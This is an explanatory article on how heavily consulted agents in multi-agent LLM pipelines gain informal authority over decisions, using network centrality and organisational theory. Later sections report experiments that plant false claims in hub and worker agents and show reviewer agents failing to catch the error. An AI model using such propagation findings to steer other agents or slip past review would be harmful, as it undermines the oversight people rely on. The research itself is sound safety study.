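# How frequently consulted agents gain informal authority in multi-agent pipelines

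## Permission, advice and position in a system of agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database or a payment service, and decides from the results what to do next. A pipeline divides one task among several agents, which pass results to one another. No single agent then has to hold all the material, and a developer can give each agent only the tools its part needs.

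Pipelines differ in how work is assigned. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends starting most projects with an orchestrator. This agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to worker agents and combines their results. Other designs have no orchestrator. On a message bus, agents publish events, and a router delivers each event to the agents that subscribe to its topic. With shared state, all the agents read from and write to a common store.

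An orchestrator is usually also a hub, an agent that many others consult or receive messages from. Anthropic's guide describes it as a bottleneck because workers can share discoveries only through it, and details often get lost after several such handoffs. But an agent can become a hub without managing anyone. In one of the guide's examples, a security system, a triage agent sorts alerts, specialised agents investigate them, a context-gathering agent answers the investigators' requests for background, and another agent then decides the response. The context-gathering agent doesn't assign or approve anything, but every investigation may depend on the information it returns.

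Formal permission is what a system's access rules let an agent do or approve. An agent has informal authority when it can determine what other agents do because they adopt its answers, even though no permission gives it that power. An agent adopts an answer when it uses another agent's claim as a premise for its own output or action.

### A refund pipeline

Suppose a shop handles refunds with five agents and no orchestrator.

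| Agent | Task | What it asks the records agent | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the customer's message | Which order is this? | Open a case |
| Records | Looks up orders and customers | – | Read data only |
| Policy | Applies the refund rules | When did the order arrive? | Rule on a case |
| Payment | Sends the money | How much did the customer pay? | Pay refunds |
| Notifier | Writes to the customer | What is the customer's address? | Send email |

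The shop accepts returns for thirty days. On 20 April a customer asks for a refund on a coffee machine that arrived on 1 March, fifty days earlier. The customer also bought a filter, which arrived on 1 April. When the policy agent asks for the delivery date, the records agent reads the filter's row and answers 1 April. The policy agent counts nineteen days and rules that the shop owes a refund. The payment agent asks for the price of the machine, gets the correct figure and pays it. The notifier sends a confirmation.

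No agent broke a rule. The records agent read data it was allowed to read, and the payment agent did its job by paying an approved refund. Delegation tokens, the signed credentials that carry a permission from one agent to the next, would show that the payment agent was entitled to pay, but they would not cover the delivery date, which decided the outcome. If the records agent had answered 1 March, the shop would not have paid the refund.

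The records agent made a small judgement when it chose which row of the database answered the question. A wrong date in the database would have caused the same payment, but the database was right, so this was not an ordinary data error. An agent in its place may also summarise a customer's history or answer a question such as whether the customer has a good reason for returning the goods late. The more judgement its answers involve, the more of the decision it makes.

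People who work with AI systems face the same split. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to an action, so an actor may have the right to propose something but not to approve it. Whoever controls which evidence or alternatives the others see can still shape the decision. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that trust and accepted rights can each exist without the other: employees may have to follow a system's recommendations while distrusting them, or may trust its advice but deny that it has any right to direct them. Organisational rules can also turn advice into something close to a command, for example by making a recommendation the default and asking staff to justify any departure from it. The refund pipeline has an unwritten default of this kind, because the policy agent uses whatever date it receives.

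### Measuring position

In a consultation graph, each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from each agent to any other agent it asked or read. The graph of the refund pipeline has five agents and seven arrows. Four arrows point to the records agent. The other three represent smaller exchanges: the policy agent asks the intake agent what the customer wrote, the payment agent asks the policy agent for its ruling, and the notifier asks the payment agent whether the money has gone out.

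Centrality measures how well placed a node is in such a graph. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) compares the standard measures, three of which matter most for consultation. In what follows, $n$ is the number of agents, and $g_{ij}$ is $1$ if agent $i$ asks agent $j$ and $0$ otherwise.

In-degree counts the agents that ask agent $i$. Dividing by the largest possible count, $n-1$, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

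$$d_i^{\text{in}}=\sum_j g_{ji}, \qquad c_i^{\text{deg}}=\frac{d_i^{\text{in}}}{n-1}.$$

The other four agents all query the records agent, so its in-degree is 4 and its score is 4/4 = 1. The intake, policy and payment agents each have an in-degree of 1 and a score of 0.25. No agent queries the notifier, so its in-degree and score are both 0.

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair $j,k$, let $\nu(j,k)$ be the number of shortest paths between them and $\nu(i:j,k)$ the number of those that pass through $i$. Then, with the sum running over all pairs that exclude $i$,

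$$c_i^{\text{bet}}=\frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{(j,k)}\frac{\nu(i:j,k)}{\nu(j,k)}.$$

Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if agents with high scores ask it. Each score is proportional to the sum of the askers' scores:

$$\lambda c_i=\sum_j g_{ji}\,c_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. The definition is circular, but in a connected network whose links run both ways it has exactly one solution, up to scale.

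These are the scores for the refund pipeline. The last two columns ignore the direction of the arrows, and the eigenvector scores are scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Agent | In-degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Policy | 1 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Payment | 1 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Intake | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Notifier | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The records agent ranks first on every measure, but only because two of the columns ignore the direction of questions. When direction is included, its betweenness falls to zero, because it asks nobody and so cannot lie on a path between two other agents. Eigenvector centrality falls to zero for every agent. Nobody asks the notifier, so it scores zero. Only the notifier asks the payment agent, so that agent also scores zero, and the same reasoning applies down the chain. This happens in any pipeline where questions never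 loop back. Ignoring direction avoids the problem, but gives the notifier a fairly high score of 0.63 for asking questions.

In-degree is therefore the safest of the three for finding an agent like this one, though it is crude. It counts only how many agents ask, not how often they ask, what they ask about or what they can do with the answer. The payment agent, which can spend money, counts the same as the notifier.

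Each measure also assumes something about what moves through the network. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, sorted flows by the route they take and by whether they spread by broadcast, by copying from one node to the next, as a rumour does, or by transfer, as a parcel does. A measure suited to parcels can give misleading results for rumours. Betweenness, for instance, shows how far a node controls the information passing between others if that information mostly takes the shortest path, and *A measure of betweenness centrality* notes that in most networks it does not. An agent's answer spreads more like a rumour than a parcel. The records agent still has the date after sharing it, and the policy agent can pass the date on in a ruling without its source.

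An agent can be asked often without being believed, and no choice of measure solves this problem. Bloch and colleagues showed that all the standard measures obey a symmetry condition, under which a node's score depends on its position and never on which node it is. If the records agent were replaced with one that answers at random, and the arrows stayed the same, every score in the table would also stay the same. If the payment agent looks up each order for itself after asking, the records agent keeps its in-degree of 4 but no longer influences the payment. Eigenvector centrality comes closest to measuring influence, but only on the assumption that each agent's view is a weighted average of its neighbours' views. Experiments would have to test whether language models behave that way.

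Influence can come from model size and role labels, which a consultation graph doesn't show. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models of different sizes in one group and gave them a task with no correct answer. Across seven model families, the group's consensus moved towards the larger model's opinion. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found that role labels affected influence when agents jointly evaluated material, even when the experimenters controlled what the agents said. Roles that implied expertise or personal standing swayed the others more than roles that implied official rank. Agents in authoritative roles influenced the others by holding to their positions while ordinary agents gave way. A records agent that runs on the largest model and has "expert" in its instructions might therefore win arguments even with an in-degree of 1.

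The terms "hub" and "authority" have specific meanings in HITS, a well-known method for ranking web pages. A hub is a node that links to many others, and an authority is a node that important hubs link to. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) applies these terms to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and finds that most agents there are mainly one or the other. In HITS terms, the records agent is an authority and not a hub.

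### Officials who asked each other

The idea that giving advice brings standing is older than computer networks. In his 1955 book *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy*, the sociologist Peter Blau described sixteen officials in a United States federal law-enforcement agency. Homans (1958) quotes and summarises the case in *Social Behavior as Exchange*. The officials investigated firms and wrote reports that could lead to legal action, so mistakes were serious and doubts were common. They were supposed to take their questions to the supervisor, but they disliked exposing their ignorance to the person who rated them. They asked one another instead, which was nominally against the rules, though the supervisor usually tolerated it.

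Blau wrote that "A consultation can be considered an exchange of values". The official who asked got help in return for admitting that the colleague knew more, and the colleague gave up time but gained prestige. In the agency, these exchanges led many officials to seek out a small number of highly competent colleagues, with no change in anyone's formal rank. Blau's later book, *Exchange And Power In Social Life*, argued more generally that superior status is the reward a group gives for useful contributions.

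The same exchange also limited consultation. Askers lost more self-respect with each further request, and experts gave up more working time with each interruption for prestige that was worth less and less. So although many officials consulted the experts, none did so often. For routine help, the less competent officials paired off with colleagues of about their own level.

When an AI agent asks a question, it uses computing time and causes delay, but it loses no face. The records agent does not tire of interruptions either, at least until it reaches a limit on its capacity. If loss of face and fatigue led people in Blau's office to spread their questions among colleagues, consultation could be more concentrated in a pipeline without those pressures. Blau's case suggests this but cannot establish it, because it concerns sixteen people whose exchanges relied mainly on prestige, which has no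 obvious counterpart among programs.

### The right to decide and the control of decisions

Blau explains why people go to an expert, and Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains why someone with the right to overrule the expert may not do so. The paper defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its account, whoever has the relevant information holds real authority.

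In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first, some of them very bad. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability $E$, the subordinate with probability $e$. The superior's best project pays $B$, while the subordinate's favourite pays the superior only $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. A superior who has learned the payoffs picks the best project and ignores the advice. A superior who has not learned them does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly and risk a disaster. With $g_P(E)$ as the cost of the superior's effort, the superior's expected payoff is

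$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The middle term represents rubber-stamping, which occurs with probability $(1-E)e$. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, while the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

The payment agent corresponds to the superior and the records agent to the subordinate. If the payment agent checks the facts itself in one case out of ten, and the records agent has an answer in nineteen out of twenty, the records agent's answer determines 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of the refunds. These figures are only illustrative, but the result depends little on how permissions are allocated.

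The model also predicts that the superior will check less when the subordinate is better informed (higher $e$) or better aligned (higher $\alpha$). The superior chooses effort $E$ so that $(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$, where the right-hand side is the burden of a little more checking, and a higher $e$ or $\alpha$ lowers the left-hand side. A good adviser thus reduces the supervision that would catch its mistakes. Superiors also check less when decisions are urgent, or when they have many subordinates and less attention for each. A payment agent with a long queue of refunds and a target of a few seconds for each is both overloaded and short of time.

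Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. In the model, conflict comes from differing interests, but the records agent can cause a wrong payment with no interest of its own, just by misreading a row. A subordinate in the model who has learned nothing also prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, whereas language models often answer anyway. Approving the proposal is the superior's best choice partly because uninformed subordinates admit their ignorance, so rubber-stamping proposals from an agent that guesses with confidence is more dangerous than the model implies.

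*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if the managers still give final approval. That authority is harder to measure than to define. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. They also suggested finding out whom others in the organisation court. In-degree is a rough version of that second test.

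### Four claims

The refund pipeline shows that an agent without permissions could hold informal authority. Whether frequently consulted agents hold it in working systems depends on four claims, any of which could be false.

1. Consultation concentrates on a few agents. In the refund pipeline a designer drew the arrows, so the concentration proves nothing about what agents would do if they could choose whom to ask. Testing the claim also takes a score for the whole network. As *Evaluating Global Measures of Network Centralization* (2025) points out, scores for single nodes identify hubs without capturing how far those hubs dominate. One common method adds up the gaps between the highest in-degree and every other, and divides by the largest total possible. For the refund pipeline that gives 13/16, or 0.81, where 1 would mean that every question went to one agent.

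2. Other agents adopt the answers unchecked. Evidence for this has to come from what the agents do with an answer, for example from whether a false one changes their output. The number of questions cannot supply it.

3. Errors therefore spread, and spread further from a hub than from a worker agent. This does not follow automatically from the first two claims. The policy agent might notice that the customer's own message gives a different delivery date, and a single check of that kind would stop the payment.

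4. Permission settings do not show any of this. *AuthorityLens* (2026) argues in general terms that permission modes and workflow roles describe how a system is meant to operate, while authority depends on the outcomes that agents can actually bring about. An auditor who ranked the five refund agents by their permissions would put the records agent last.

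## An experiment in which agents choose whom to consult

To test whether consultation concentrates on a few agents without a designer arranging it, researchers have to let agents form their own links. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, did this with language-model agents that answered questions or debated. They looked for preferential attachment, in which agents that already have many links gain new ones faster than the rest. The web grows partly in this way, because people link to pages they have come across, which are mostly well known, and those links make the pages better known.

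Each question came with five snippets of text, and each agent held only one of them, so the agents had a reason to communicate. The question-answering task used passages from old books. For the debates, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions such as whether language-learning apps can make someone fluent. Every network contained two types of agent, R and B, which differed in their underlying model, the role given in their instructions, or both.

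### How the links form

Each run starts with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and lasts 100 steps. At each step, a controlling program called the administrator picks one of three events at random.

| Event | Chance | Sources | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer offers information | 25% | The new agent | Existing agents |
| A newcomer receives offers | 25% | Existing agents | The new agent |
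| No newcomer | 50% | Existing agents | Existing agents |

The administrator then draws three pairs, each with a source and a receiver. The source writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver reads this pitch along with the source's snippet, role and model name, and accepts or rejects the offer. If it accepts, it sets the weight of the link on three scales: up to 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to three extra rounds of conversation, and a level of reasoning effort from 0 to 3. The administrator rescales the weights so that each step adds a total of one unit on each scale.

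The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents. But with the default settings, a new agent joins at only about half of the 100 steps, so a typical run ends with about 54 agents.

Receivers in this experiment can only respond to sources that the administrator has picked and that are advertising themselves; they don't look for advisers. A receiver is more like a manager deciding which callers to listen to than like the policy agent, which asks for a delivery date because it needs one.

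### The influence ratio

Links in this network run from source to receiver, opposite to the arrows in a consultation graph. An agent with many outgoing links here therefore corresponds to the records agent, which receives many questions.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence at step $t$ by dividing what its agents send by what they receive:

$$I^t(R)=\frac{D^t_{\text{out}}(R)}{D^t_{\text{in}}(R)}.$$

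Here $D^t_{\text{out}}(R)$ is the total weight of the links leaving type-R agents, summed over the three scales, and $D^t_{\text{in}}(R)$ is the total weight of the links entering them. Every link leaves one agent and enters another, so if one type's ratio is above 1, the other's must be below 1.

The ratio is an odd measure of centrality because it rises not only when an agent sends more but also when it receives less. An agent that sends 2 units of information and receives 0.5 scores 4, while one that sends 10 and receives 5 scores only 2, despite supplying five times as much information.

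### Why the shares settle

The administrator does not draw agents evenly. It first picks a type, and it favours the type that already has more communication. The chance that a receiver is of type R is

$$\pi_R=\frac{D_{\text{in}}(R)+\delta N(R)}{D_{\text{in}}+\delta N},$$

where $N(R)$ is the number of type-R agents, $N$ is the number of all agents, and $D_{\text{in}}$ is the total weight received by both types. The constant $\delta$, set to 1.5, keeps quiet agents in play. The same formula with outgoing weights gives the chance that a source is of type R. Having picked a type, the administrator picks an agent of that type at random. If type R makes up half the agents but has sent 60 per cent of the communication, it supplies the source in about 58 per cent of later draws.

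Neither type eventually takes over, because half the steps bring in a newcomer, which is equally likely to be of either type, and $\delta$ gives every agent some chance of being drawn however little it has communicated. Both pull the network towards an even split, while the receivers' preferences and the uneven draws pull it away. The network settles where a type's expected share of new communication equals its current share. Below that point the type is expected to gain more than its current share, and above it less, so its share tends to move back. Random swings also fade, because each step adds the same amount to a growing total. After 100 steps, a single step can move a share by only about one percentage point.

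The paper proves that there is exactly one such resting point if the feedback is weak enough. The default settings do not meet the proof's condition, because a bound that must be below 1 is at least 1.6. A network can still settle without meeting this condition. Once the researchers had estimated the receivers' preferences, the same equations predicted the simulated shares fairly well. The average error was about 10 per cent for a network of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini agents, and 11 per cent for a network of two Gemini models.

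### Strong models and favoured roles

Within a model family, the stronger model usually became more central. GPT-4.1 became more central than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B, though the size of the gap varied with the task. Across families, proprietary models generally became more central than open ones (GPT over Llama, Gemini over Qwen, and Grok over Mistral).

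Role prompts produced gaps in influence even when every agent ran on the same model. Explainers had more influence than Verifiers, Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective Analysts, and Proponents more than Opponents. All three gaps persisted when the researchers gave the less influential role the stronger model. For example, Explainers on a weaker Gemini model still had more influence than Verifiers on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper calls this a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep qualified people out of senior posts.

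It isn't clear what the receivers were responding to. They could see each source's model name, so they could favour GPT-4.1 over its smaller version without noticing any difference between the pitches. The prompt also told them to judge reliability by "the persuasiveness, representativeness, and confidence of its pitch", which rewards persuasive writing. *Belief in Authority* had found that role labels alone can shift influence. Without runs that hide the model names, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from better information.

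The ratio also creates a problem for the role results. An Explainer's job is to send information, while a Verifier's job is to receive claims and check them. A Verifier that reads everything and sends back one short verdict would score low even if that verdict decided the answer. Both kinds of analyst have material to contribute, so this explanation fits them less well, and the effect of roles is probably not just a product of the measure.

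### True and false claims from central agents

Once a network had formed, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze its links and ran it for five more rounds on each of 50 questions. False claims that began with central agents reached more of the network than those that began at the edge, which often spread no further. True evidence from central agents also spread more widely. Experiments with planted errors can test this effect of position more directly.

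The account of this test is hard to follow because the text compares central agents with peripheral ones, while the results caption compares networks with more reliable central agents to networks with less reliable ones. Truthfulness rose over the rounds in the networks with more reliable central agents and fell in the others. Every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference in reliability cannot have come from the model.

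The researchers also tried weakening the attachment. They subtracted a constant $\beta$ from the weight of each link from the favoured role to the other role, for instance from an Explainer to a Verifier, and stopped at zero:

$$w_\beta=\max(w-\beta,\,0).$$

A larger $\beta$ improved the answers when the favoured agents were less reliable, though only modestly in question answering, but it made the answers worse when those agents were more reliable. The pattern was the same in the debates.

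This intervention is narrower than the word "attachment" suggests. It keeps the formula for drawing agents the same and reduces only what agents in one role hear from agents in the other. Hearing less from unreliable agents helps, as expected. But the result complicates redesigning the links in a pipeline, because it means that spreading consultation more evenly can do harm. A designer would first have to find out which agents are reliable.

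### How much of the concentration is built in

Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the hierarchy is "jointly shaped by visibility feedback and LLM collaboration decisions". They defend the uneven draws as realistic, since showing every agent to every other would use too many resources. This is a fair defence, because an agent in a large system may well find its advisers through a directory or a router that ranks them by past use. But for the first of the four claims, it matters how much of the concentration comes from the agents and how much from the administrator.

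The prompt does not include the number of links a source already has, so receivers can prefer a source only for its pitch, snippet, role or model, not for its popularity. The feedback that makes prominent sources more prominent comes from the administrator's formula.

That formula enlarges a preference that receivers already have, but it does not create a lasting gap on its own. If receivers treat both types alike, the paper's equations settle at an even split under the default settings, whatever the early lead. In a hypothetical example, receivers give type-R sources one and a half times the weight they give type-B sources. If the administrator drew both types equally often, type R would end up sending about 55 per cent of the communication. With the uneven draws, it sends about 62 per cent, and the influence ratios move from 1.10 and 0.90 to 1.24 and 0.76. The draws can therefore more than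 double the gap.

The evidence is weaker still for individual hubs, which matter more to a pipeline than the average of a type. Within a type, the administrator draws agents at random, so its formula does not favour any particular agent. The paper reports that a few agents nevertheless gathered many links, and contrasts this with a random graph in which every pair is equally likely to connect. That is a weak baseline for a growing network, because an agent present from the start has 100 steps in which to collect links, while one that joins at step 90 has only ten. Some agents would end up with far more links than others even if receivers accepted offers at random.

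The tasks also limit what the result shows. With two types of agent and questions written or adapted for the experiment, the choice is mostly between a favoured label and another label. In a real pipeline the agents have different tools, and the best reason to consult the records agent is that it can read the database. One of the paper's sample questions is similar. It asks for the name of a place that a trader praised, and a single snippet contains the whole answer, so the agent worth consulting is the one with that snippet, whatever its type.

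### Whether models prefer well-connected partners

A cleaner test would show a model how many links each candidate has and draw the candidates evenly. Papachristou and Yuan (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*. They first grew networks to 200 nodes, adding one node at a time. For each new node, a model saw the whole existing network and chose a node to connect to. Every model picked well-connected nodes more often than chance would predict. The preference was weakest in GPT-3.5 and stronger in more capable models.

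They then turned to records of real networks: friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts within a company. They removed one of a person's links and asked a model, acting as that person, to choose a new contact from a list. In one version, they drew the other candidates at random from people the person did not know. To separate the reasons for a choice, they fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to $d^{\theta}$, where $d$ is the candidate's number of links, with similar terms for shared attributes and shared contacts. If $\theta$ is 0, the number of links makes no difference, and if it is 1, having twice as many links makes a candidate twice as likely to be chosen.

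In the Swarthmore College network, $\theta$ was 0.19 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Llama 3 70B, so doubling a candidate's links raised the odds of choosing that candidate by about 14 and 31 per cent respectively. Similarity had a larger effect than the number of links. In the company network, the effect of similarity reversed. Agents playing subordinates preferred to connect with managers and gave career advancement as their reason.

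So models do have some preference for well-connected partners that doesn't come from an uneven draw, but it is mild on realistic data. Papachristou and Yuan also tried candidate lists made by a recommendation system that relied partly on link counts. This strengthened whichever preference was already dominant, which in the company network was the preference for well-connected people. The effect resembles that of the administrator's formula in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment.

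A survey of about 200 people, who made the same kinds of choice as the models, points to another possible cause of concentration. The models gave the reasons for a choice much the same order of importance as the people did, but one model's choices were far more consistent with each other than different people's choices were. Agents that run on the same model may therefore all settle on one adviser where a group of people would settle on several. However, the study used older models, and choosing a friend or a business contact is not the same as choosing whom to ask about a delivery date.

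Concentration can also arise among agents that start out identical. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, ran groups of 8 to 512 agents with the same model, prompt and tools on coding, planning and question-answering benchmarks. They logged every time an agent revised, contradicted, merged or delegated work from an earlier claim, and found that claims with more of this activity went on to attract more. In the largest groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents did up to 34 per cent of the work.

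This is closer to a pipeline than a choice of friends is, and no difference in model or role can explain it. But the 34 per cent measures how many claims an agent produced, and an agent can write a lot that nobody reads. Contradictions also count as activity, so a claim may attract attention because the other agents think it is wrong. Venkatesh and Cui also fixed who could talk to whom, and one of their layouts was a star, which has a hub by design.

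### Concentration in live networks

Several groups have measured networks of agents outside the laboratory. Their data cover trust links, comments and payments rather than questions asked within a working pipeline, so they provide only indirect evidence about the first claim.

In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, Calin (2026) examined 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, a communication network Calin had built. Two agents must agree to trust each other before they can exchange messages. The most common number of trust links per agent was 3, and the highest was 39. The five best-connected agents accounted for 8.7 per cent of the links. The whole-network score, which was 0.81 for the refund pipeline, is only about 0.05 for this network when adapted for links that run both ways. The best-connected agent listed no capabilities, so advertised expertise is unlikely to explain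 its position. Encryption hides what the agents ask each other. Many links also joined agents that had registered at about the same time, so they may reflect a shared setup script more than a choice.

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, attention is more concentrated. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, linked each commenter to the author of the post or comment it answered, and found that the top tenth of accounts received nearly half of the links. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, the top 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of all engagement. The same agents held about 46 per cent of the betweenness, so they were even more dominant as go-betweens than as centres of attention.

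*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from the same site. Even the accounts that drew the most comments received only a small part of the total, and none became a lasting authority. The findings are compatible because a tenth of the accounts in Hou and Ji's data is about 1,700 accounts, which can share half the attention without any of them becoming a hub for the rest. *Let There Be Claws* also found that early arrivals had collected far more upvotes, though that result is not corrected for their extra time on the site. Humans write the instructions for Moltbook's agents, and outsiders cannot reliably tell which accounts people operate themselves.

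Payments for data may be the nearest public equivalent to consultation, since an agent that pays for an answer presumably has a use for it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) analysed about 137 million payments, worth $44 million, over 280 days on x402, a protocol that lets software buy data and computing power. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything, was above 0.98 for both payers and recipients. But 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious and another 64 per cent moved money within a cluster of linked accounts, so most of the apparent demand came from operators paying themselves. Call logs from a pipeline would need a similar check, because a test script or a faulty retry loop can also send thousands of questions to one agent.

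## The same error planted in a hub agent and in a worker agent

The simplest way to test whether position matters is to plant the same false claim in a hub agent and in a worker agent and compare how far it spreads from each. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, did this in two agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building pipelines. They also followed a planted error through six frameworks and built a mathematical model of its spread.

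### When an agent has adopted an error

The model tracks one false claim, $m$, which may contradict the facts or the evidence in front of the agent. In the refund pipeline, the records agent's answer of 1 April contradicts both, because the correct row was available to the agent.

An agent adopts $m$ if its output states or logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion relies on the claim without stating it and would fail if the claim were removed from the agent's context. For example, the policy agent can rule that the shop owes a refund without mentioning a date, but the ruling has no basis without 1 April. An agent that repeats a claim only to reject it has not adopted it. A search for "1 April" would therefore miss the policy agent's ruling and might wrongly include an objection.

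In the model, each agent $i$ has a probability $s_i(t)$ of having adopted the claim by round $t$. Coverage, $S(t)$, is the average of these probabilities over all agents. If coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds, Xie and colleagues call this a false consensus.

From one round to the next, the probabilities change as follows:

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

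Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 otherwise, so these values define a consultation graph. The spread rate $\beta$ is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking another source.

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picks it up from at least one of the agents it reads. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and an agent without the claim reads two agents that hold it, the chance that it adopts the claim is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent.

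### When a small error grows

At the start, when few agents hold the claim, every $s_i$ is small. The factor $1-s_i(t)$ is then close to 1, and the chance of picking up the claim is close to the sum of the separate chances, $\beta\sum_j a_{ij}s_j(t)$. With the probabilities in a column $\mathbf{s}$ and the links in a table $A$, the rule becomes

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl[(1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr]\mathbf{s}(t),$$

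where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $\mathbf{s}$ unchanged. Let $\rho(A)$ be the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which is the factor by which passing a quantity along all the links eventually multiplies it each round. The claim then grows by a factor of about $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. This is above 1 when

$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta.$$

Adding links usually raises $\rho(A)$, but whether denser networks are riskier depends on how much exposure each link carries. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) found this after deriving a similar condition in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. If every link carries the same exposure, more links mean more spread. If each sender divides a fixed amount of exposure among its readers, the threshold is the same for every network. The first case fits the records agent better, since its answer to the policy agent is no less convincing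 when the payment agent also asks.

### A star with one hub and four workers

Suppose a hub reads four workers, and each worker reads only the hub. Let $x$ be the hub's weight in the eigenvector and $y$ each worker's. Then $\rho x=4y$ and $\rho y=x$, so $\rho^2=4$, which gives $\rho=2$ and $x=2y$. An error that starts in the hub therefore initially contributes twice as much to the fastest-growing pattern as the same error in a worker.

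For a star of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.67 and $\delta$ at zero. If the hub starts with the error, each worker adopts it in the first round with probability 0.67. Expected coverage is then (1 + 4 × 0.67)/5, or about 74 per cent. If a worker starts with it, only the hub can pick it up in the first round, and coverage is (1 + 0.67)/5, or about 33 per cent. Applying the rule repeatedly gives these figures:

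| Round | Coverage from a hub seed | Coverage from a worker seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 74% | 33% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

In the model, then, the error's starting position mostly affects how fast it spreads. The gap between hub and worker is 40 points after one round and 4 after four. Speed still matters in a pipeline that acts quickly, such as the refund pipeline. It passes each answer on once and then pays, so it would stop near the top of the table, where the gap is still large.

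The estimates of $\beta$ and $\delta$ come from five agents exchanging messages for five rounds, with 20 trials per network. The researchers planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword.

| Network | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | $\rho(A)$ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links both ways | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Chain, links one way | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
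| Mesh, every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The chain doesn't satisfy the growth condition, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. No link leads back to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and $\beta\rho(A)$ is below $\delta$. The condition tests whether an error can keep multiplying as it goes round loops, but an error can travel to the end of a chain without any loops.

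The refund pipeline has no loops either, which is why every agent in it scored zero on eigenvector centrality. Its $\rho(A)$ is also zero, although a wrong answer from the records agent can reach all four other agents in one step. A designer relying on the condition would wrongly conclude that such a pipeline was safe.

The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely. However, agents have no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword, so a recovery rate near zero reveals little about how they would handle false claims. The fitting procedure also started every agent at the same average coverage, regardless of where the codeword started, so it did not test the gap between hub and worker seeds.

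### The error in six frameworks

In the next experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningful error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. Each team's three or four agents formed a chain in LangChain and MetaGPT and a star around a supervisor or manager in LangGraph and CrewAI. In AutoGen and CAMEL, they formed a mesh in which every agent read a shared conversation.

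The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached 89.2 per cent of agents on average, with large differences between runs. The error moved along the chains one agent at a time. In LangGraph it had reached most of the team by the second step, and in the shared conversations it reached almost every agent within three steps.

The error spread completely through some teams that had an agent assigned to review the work. A reviewer needs another source to discover that a plausible notice is out of date. If it sees only work that relies on the notice, everything will look consistent.

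### Hub seeds against worker seeds

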